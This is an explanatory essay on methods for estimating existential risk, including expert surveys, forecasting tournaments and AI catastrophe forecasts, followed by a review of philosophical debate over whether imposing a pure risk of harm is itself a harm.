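σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of a hundred experts cuts the error to a tenth of a single expert's if their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.25, the error never falls below half, so adding more experts can't do better than four independent ones.

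Independent estimates are hard to get in this field. Organisers often run surveys at conferences, where people have been talking to each other all day, and Beard and colleagues doubt that anonymous online forms would fix this in such a close-knit community. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates. One of them, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, labelled a figure of about 5 per cent as an opinion formed before updating on other people's views, which is the kind of estimate surveys should collect.

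Surveys that report medians have another problem, which the co-authors mention without a worked example. Suppose three experts each estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that it then causes extinction.

| | Superintelligence | Extinction if it comes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second expert | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Third expert | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
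| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25 per cent, but the median expert thinks the chance of extinction is 9 per cent. Using means doesn't solve the problem, since they also multiply to 25 per cent here, while the mean of the experts' individual products is about 20 per cent. Multiplying each expert's answers together before pooling the results avoids the problem, but this is possible only if the individual answers are published.

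### Four early numbers for AI

Rowe and Beard listed four estimates of the danger from AI in the appendix to their 2018 working paper. The estimates are now mostly of historical interest, but people still quote them.

The oldest of these surveys is an informal one that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom handed out at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. People who attend such a conference presumably worry about catastrophes more than most, and Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution.

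Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached about 550 people, including participants in conferences on AI and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents gave the worst outcome a mean probability of 18 per cent. Rowe and Beard report this as the probability of extinction, but the questionnaire's term was "existential catastrophe", which can include futures where people survive. The figure is also a mean, so a few very worried respondents could have pulled it well above the typical answer.

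Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a range of 0 to 10 per cent over the next hundred years, both for an impact that might eventually lead to permanent collapse and for permanent collapse or extinction itself. Using the same range for both suggests that they had little to go on. They listed two sources, the 2008 conference survey and a blog post with its comments, so their range does not independently support the 5 per cent figure at its midpoint.

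Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines reach human level. Beard and colleagues call this survey an honourable exception to the generally poor standard. But researchers who didn't reply may have held different views, and small changes in how the questions were asked led to inconsistent forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive.

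The 5 per cent estimates from 2008 and 2017 are not directly comparable, because the earlier one accounts for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive this century, while the later one has no deadline and assumes that human-level AI is developed.

### Weights and wagers

A researcher can give more weight to experts who seem more reliable. In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the researcher knows or can soon find out, and those who do well get more weight in the final average. Studies have found that this works better than simple averaging. Willy Aspinall and Jonathan Bamber tested consistency by asking the same experts the same question about sea level two years apart. Consistent experts might deserve more weight, though an expert may change an answer because they have learned something.

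The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and found that some, the "superforecasters", were consistently accurate. Beard and colleagues repeat the common claim that superforecasters outperformed even subject experts and intelligence professionals. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the main study behind this claim used different methods to pool each group's forecasts, and that the two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets.

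Their accuracy also drops noticeably on questions more than a year ahead, and nobody knows whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Scoring is also a poor way to compare forecasts of rare events. The project used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. A single forecast of 70 per cent for something that does happen scores 0.09, roughly 900 times the difference between those two scores. So even if we can identify good election forecasters from their track records, we can't tell from those records which of them is right about a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

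Rowe and Beard rated Cooke's method High for both rigour and uncertainty in 2018. By 2020, the ratings for weighted aggregation had dropped to Low/Medium for rigour and Low for uncertainty. The lower ratings are right for estimating extinction risk, but they would be too low for estimating next year's flu cases.

Prediction markets are another way to reward accuracy. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price reflects how likely they think it is. But a contract that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because nobody will be there to collect. The opposite contract, which pays £1 if we survive, doesn't help either, because money left in a bank would also be lost in an extinction. A trader therefore loses nothing by buying the contract instead, however likely extinction seems.

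The forecasting site Metaculus uses points instead of money and asks people to answer its extinction question in good faith. In July 2019 the median was 1 per cent and the mean 8 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The economist Robin Hanson suggested buying and selling places in survival shelters, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested betting on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. Near misses work well for asteroids because geometry relates the chance of a miss to the chance of a hit, but nobody has anything comparable for AI.

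### Making experts explain themselves

Beard and colleagues put more hope in improving the judgements themselves. Even an hour's training in probability makes forecasters noticeably more accurate. Skilled interviewing may help too. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why not, and what such a disease would have to be like. The experts then gave fairly similar estimates, except for one who argued that public health measures would always stop it. His questions drew out reasons a questionnaire would have missed, but an interviewer who argues with experts until they accept the premise may also influence their estimates.

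In the Delphi technique, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously and revise their answers in rounds. Those with extreme answers must justify them, in the hope that the group will converge. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), participants argue directly about their differences without trying to reach consensus, then submit final estimates anonymously for pooling.

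At the time of the 2020 paper, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk. Rowe and his co-authors named two prime candidates for structured elicitation. One was AI, because so many of the existing surveys were unstructured, and the other was any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report.

Rowe and Beard had doubts about their own advice. Some experts may change their answers to avoid holding up the group, especially if an unusual answer brings extra work. Others may refuse to change theirs and pull the result towards their own view. Discussion can push people towards more extreme views, and the choice of experts may determine the answer. They were less troubled by a panel that fails to agree. A Delphi study of hepatitis C found no consensus on the probabilities it sought, and they thought a result like this would be valuable in a field prone to overconfidence.

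### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament close to what they had asked for. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast long-range risks, answered dozens of short-range questions, and worked through four stages of discussion. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what others would say.

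The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall median forecasts, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* covers the forecasts about AI. Here, a "catastrophe" means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
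| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable than people should make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The second is harder to explain without bias, though it concerns their judgement of other people rather than of the risk.

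In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, recalling hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The Institute's follow-up in 2023 dealt with much of this. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Neither group came much closer to the other, so a poor format can't be the whole explanation. The hours also support the Low rating for accessibility that Beard and colleagues gave structured elicitation.

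In this tournament, the selection of experts was a bigger problem than pressure to reach consensus. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, but only 19 per cent of the superforecasters did. The expert median may therefore reflect who signed up and stayed as much as what specialists in general believe.

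The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An Institute staff member expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect, a factor of 10,000, would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the groups on AI.

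By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall, and that both did better than educated members of the public. Weighting forecasts by accuracy would therefore give experts and superforecasters about equal weight, which would not settle the dispute between them.

Both groups had also underestimated progress in AI. This gives the superforecasters some reason to raise their estimates, since they more than quadrupled their figure for extinction from AI when asked to assume that AI able to match people or transform the economy arrives by 2070. But four times their original 0.38 per cent is about 1.5 per cent, half of the experts' estimate without that assumption, so faster progress alone would not necessarily close the gap.

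### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, which it surveys every month along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another assuming that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

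| Median expert, AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits the later two dates. Experts could also have had in mind that a world with rapid progress might have weaker regulation or fiercer competition, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths.

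To find AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share for each survey respondent and then took the median, which is the correct order and easy to get wrong. The median share was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress.

Combining the two columns into a single estimate would require weighting them by how likely each scenario is. An earlier wave's figure of 23 per cent for rapid progress by 2030 can't serve as a weight, because it is the experts' average prediction of what share of panellists would say that the rapid scenario matched the world best. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent would say so, the average would be 23 per cent even though nobody expected that scenario to be chosen most often. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported the figure as a plain probability, but corrected the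 wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected.

In the spring of 2026 the panel also considered when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree it exists before 2100 and, if so, gave 2050 as the median date. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, which is lower than the common shorthand "AGI by 2050" suggests. They would reach even odds only some time between 2050 and 2065.

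Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a slightly earlier year, 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' figure. The comparison is loose because the people on the two panels differ, but it suggests that superforecasters and experts disagree more about what advanced AI would do than about when it will arrive.

The 2026 panel also made a forecast that can eventually be checked. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about this smaller kind of disaster. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035.

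## Is a risk of harm itself a harm?

People estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe because of the harm it would do. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) considered smaller dangers and asked whether exposing someone to a risk harms them even if the bad outcome never happens. Suppose Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, who is walking on the pavement and never notices her. Most people would say that Beth wrongs Adam, but it is less clear that she harms him.

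Adam faces a pure risk, meaning one that never leads to the harm it threatens and that the person at risk is unaware of. Because the car neither injured nor frightened him, we can consider the risk alone. The Risk Harm Thesis is that imposing a risk of harm on someone can itself harm that person. The three philosophers Rowe criticises all accept this thesis for pure risks.

All three also use Joel Feinberg's account of harm, which defines harming someone as setting back their legitimate interests. Feinberg distinguishes people's own goals, such as a successful career, from "welfare interests" like health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever their goals are. Defenders of the thesis hold that a risk can set back welfare interests.

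If they are right, we have an extra reason not to endanger people, since we already have reason not to harm them. The answer also affects compensation, because many people think a wrongdoer owes it only to those they have harmed. If that is true and pure risks are harms, a drunk driver who gets home without an accident may owe something to everyone on the route. Rowe notes that David McCarthy disagrees and thinks we can owe people compensation for risks that didn't harm them. The answer also matters for person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. A person who holds such a view but denies that pure risks are harms can't say that Beth's driving was bad for Adam on the grounds that the risk harmed him.

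### Losing a safe option

John Oberdiek's defence of the thesis starts from Joseph Raz's idea that people need an adequate range of acceptable options to lead lives of their own. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, so he has lost an option even if he never goes that way. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) quotes at length Oberdiek's example of a bullet that passes just beside your head without your noticing. One step to the left would have killed you, so for that moment you were less free to move safely. Oberdiek thinks this harms you even though you felt nothing, because our lives include more than our bodies and experiences. Many people similarly think that a betrayal can harm someone who never finds out about it.

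Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. He rejects a purely objective measure because the probability of an injury depends heavily on how one describes the risk, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

Rowe answers with a case called Russian Roulette Aggressor. Adam is sitting on a park bench, and Beth, whom he hasn't noticed, is aiming a six-shooter at him. She means to load one bullet but loads a blank by mistake, and pulls the trigger. Beth reasonably believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing him, but the gun can't hurt him. The risk exists only in her mind, and "a credence itself cannot plausibly set back anything". Rowe calls this the Interference Objection. Parr and Slavny had already pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk?* (2019) that many pure risks exist only in the mind of the person taking them.

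Oberdiek might reply that having enough safe options is not a physical interest, so it can be set back without anything touching Adam. But a path with a trap is unsafe because the trap is there, and there is nothing like that at the bench. If Adam noticed the gun, he would no longer feel safe there, but then his fear would be the harm and the risk would no longer be pure.

This works against a risk that is only a belief, but Oberdiek's own examples contain a real trap and a real bullet. In a footnote, Rowe says that an objective version of Oberdiek's view would fail for the same reasons as other objective accounts, but he dismisses it too quickly. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes someone who secretly locks one of two doors before another person, choosing between them, goes through the unlocked one. We could know for certain that she would never try the locked door and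 still think that she had one option fewer. But the lock removed that option, not a probability of harm. The locked door would certainly have stopped her, just as the trap would certainly have caught Adam. So Oberdiek may be right that some people who endanger others also harm them, even if the risk is not what harms them.

His account also leaves out too many victims. Placani points out that someone in a coma has no choices to lose, and Bowen says the same of babies. Another reviewer in Jotwell objected that victims of pure risks sometimes have just as many choices as before, so talk of "limiting" their options is a metaphor.

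### The bingo machine

*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) instead used an objective notion of risk, based on frequencies rather than anyone's beliefs. Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting a person's preference makes them worse off. Exposing someone to an unwanted chance of harm therefore makes them worse off. This view can explain why danger might harm a passer-by but not a climber who seeks it out.

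Rowe uses a second case, Deadly Bingo, to discuss this view. Beth builds a lottery machine with twenty balls and connects it to a loaded gun pointed at Adam on his bench. If ball 13 comes out, the gun fires. On a single draw, Adam has a one-in-twenty chance of dying, and this time the chance is real. Rowe then asks when the risk begins to harm Adam.

The risk can't harm Adam when Beth builds the machine, because there is no risk until she switches it on. It can't harm him when a ball comes out either, because by then it is settled whether the gun fires. So the harm would have to occur when she presses the start button and the balls begin to tumble. Against this answer, Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows every cause at work and foresees that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian who looks after Adam's interests and learns of this prediction wouldn't pay anything to have the machine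 switched off, because she knows the gun won't fire. But if the risk were itself a harm, it would be worth paying something to remove it.

One could object that the risk is harmful because real people can't predict the draw. But the harm would then depend on our ignorance, and Rowe has already argued that risks of that kind can't interfere with anyone.

The start button is the natural answer to the question of timing, so the argument depends almost entirely on the guardian. She pays nothing because she cares only about whether the gun fires. Finkelstein could say that Adam also prefers not to be a target, and that a guardian who cared about all his preferences would pay a little to satisfy that one. Similarly, many of us would like our friends not to mock us behind our backs, even if we would never find out.

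Bowen has a better reason for setting this preference aside. Suppose Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he doesn't go, he is no better off, even though he got the snow he wanted. Similarly, Adam wants not to be at risk because he wants not to be hurt, and if he isn't hurt he has what he really wanted. Bowen allows that a few people may want to avoid risk for its own sake, and that risk might harm them. But it would be odd if pointing a gun at a sleeping stranger mattered only when the stranger had this unusual desire. Bowen concludes that risk is harmful in few cases or none, and that its moral importance must therefore come from something else.

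In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) calls the desire-based view "widely unpopular" but defends it against several objections, including the claim that being at risk is never itself a harm. *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues similarly that unwanted risks are harms. In that thesis, a person is harmed if they are worse off than they were before, whereas Bowen compares how they are with how they would otherwise have been. The difference doesn't matter in Adam's case, because his preference was not thwarted before Beth pressed the button and would not have been thwarted if she had left it alone. The disagreement is over whether thwarting that preference makes his life worse, and the example of Dan and the snow supports Bowen's position.

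### The insult of being a target

Placani defends a narrower claim, about people who deliberately raise the chance of harming someone, without that person's consent and with the aim of harming them. She argues that treating a person as a target denies that they matter as much as anyone else. This sets back their interest in dignity, which she counts among the basic interests on Feinberg's account. In one of her examples, a woman aims at her mother from a distance but can't fire because a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is still insulted and worse off. Her view also covers victims in a coma, who have dignity even if they have no choices to make.

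Rowe replies by distinguishing risky conduct from the risk itself. When Beth fires a blank at Adam, believing that it might be a bullet, she treats his life as hers to gamble with. The insult would be no greater if the bullet were real. If the insult is the same whether or not there is any chance of his dying, the harm doesn't come from that chance. Perhaps wrongful acts are harmful just because they are wrongful, but that would show only that Beth's conduct harmed Adam.

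Placani assumes that the attacker must succeed in creating a risk, but she also writes that the victim's dignity suffers even if someone somehow knows that the bullet will miss. Her second claim helps this reply, because once everyone knows that the bullet will miss, it is hard to see what could harm the victim's dignity except being targeted.

Placani could fairly reply, however, that the thesis, as Rowe words it, is about an "imposition" of a risk, which is something a person does. She could agree that a bare probability harms nobody and still hold that imposing one on purpose harms someone. If so, she and Rowe disagree partly about words. Rowe's reply also may not spare Beth from owing Adam compensation, because if the insult is a harm, he may have a claim against her whether or not her gun could have killed him.

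Anyone who counts risks as harms also faces a puzzle about adding them up, which Bowen sets out with numbers. Two people receive the same electric shock, which does each of them 100 units of harm. Beforehand, one had a 50 per cent chance of receiving it and the other 25 per cent. If being at risk is a harm in proportion to the probability, the totals are:

First person: 50 + 100 = 150

Second person: 25 + 100 = 125

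Yet it seems wrong to say that the first person ended up worse off. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the earlier harm, so each person's total harm is 100 units. Placani agrees and compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Bowen objects that the shock would then add only 50 units for the first person but 75 for the second.

That is less strange than it sounds. If cracks take half the value of one house and a quarter of the value of another that was worth the same, and both then burn down, the fire costs the first owner less, although each has lost a whole house. It is harder to answer Bowen's other complaint, that nobody has explained why the risk should count as a harm only when the shock never comes. A crack is still there if the house doesn't burn down, whereas a danger that has passed is more like a share price that fell for an hour and recovered while the owner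 was asleep.

### The best possible judgement

Stefánsson answered Rowe in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), using a different notion of objective probability taken from the philosopher Richard Bradley. On this notion, the probability of an event is how strongly an ideal reasoner would expect it if they knew everything that can be known about the relevant facts. The facts determine this probability whether or not such a reasoner exists.

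Stefánsson uses the comparison with temperature to answer the Interference Objection. On a very hot day it may be unsafe for Beth to go running, whether or not she knows how hot it is. An undetected heart condition could set back her interest in safety in the same way, even if it never causes a heart attack.

He says that Beth begins to harm Adam when she presses the button, provided that pressing it makes it objectively possible for ball 13 to come out. If a perfect predictor can foresee that it won't, the best possible judgement gives ball 13 a probability of zero. Adam is then not at risk, and the guardian's refusal to pay is not evidence about whether risks are harmful. If no such predictor is possible, Adam may really be at risk, and the guardian may well want to pay.

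This answers the predictor case neatly, but Stefánsson also says that pure risks can be harmful whether or not the world is deterministic, and that is harder to accept. Suppose that the state of the world now, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that will happen, and that it is possible to know all of this. The ideal reasoner's probability for any harm is then:

P(harm) = 1 if the harm will happen, and 0 if it will not

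A risk is pure only if the harm has a probability above zero but does not happen. In such a world, no risk meets both conditions. The Risk Harm Thesis would avoid Rowe's objection only because it would have no pure objective risks to apply to.

Stefánsson could say that even in a deterministic world nobody could measure the lottery balls precisely enough to predict the draw. The best possible judgement of the probability might then be one in twenty. But it would be above zero only because of a limit on what anyone can find out. That limit does nothing to a man on a bench, unlike heat, which affects a runner's body, so the Interference Objection applies again.

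In a footnote, Stefánsson suggests another approach, which uses "Humean" chances. These are roughly the probabilities in the best overall summary of what happens in the world, and they can lie between zero and one even if everything is determined. Ball 13 can therefore have a one-in-twenty chance of coming out even though the predictor knows that it won't. Pure risks are then possible again, but so is the guardian's case, and she still has no reason to pay.

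The reply is strongest if the world is not deterministic. Suppose the decay of a radioactive atom triggers the gun, and nothing settles beforehand whether the atom will decay. Then there can be no perfect predictor, and a guardian would certainly pay to disconnect the gun. But her willingness to pay doesn't show that the risk is itself a harm. If avoiding Adam's death is worth D to her, she should pay up to 0.05 × D to remove a 5 per cent chance of it, even if only the death would be bad for him. The thesis requires that she pay more than that, and Stefánsson gives no separate argument that she should. He has shown that Rowe's two cases don't refute the thesis, but he adds little support for it.

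### Wrong without harm

Rowe thinks imposing a risk can still be wrong, so he doesn't conclude that people may play Russian roulette with strangers. But he thinks it is less wrong than it would be if the risk were also a harm. That follows only for someone who thought the supposed harm was part of what made the act wrong. Anyone who objected to Beth's conduct simply because she gambled with Adam's life can object as strongly as before. Rowe adds that even a successful objective account would do little to help people decide what to do, because they usually can't tell what objective risk they are imposing. This is a serious problem for the account that appeals to an ideal reasoner, who may know far more than Beth ever could.

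Bowen sketches one way a risk could wrong someone without harming them. A ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone are both at rest, but the second could easily fall. Perhaps we have a right that others not put us in a position like the second ball's, where we could easily have come to harm. This would explain why Beth wrongs Adam with the bingo machine. It might even cover the case of the blank, since she could easily have picked up a bullet.

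In his doctoral thesis, *Competing claims, risk and ambiguity*, Rowe considered why imposing a risk calls for justification, apart from any resulting harm. He returned to the subject in "What Is Wrong with Imposing Risk of Harm?", which the journal *Ratio* published in 2025. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, he rejects explanations based on how bad the threatened outcome would be or on effects on the victim, such as harm, and argues for an alternative. The case of the blank shows why someone might want another explanation, since Beth's shot could not have killed Adam and had no effect on him.
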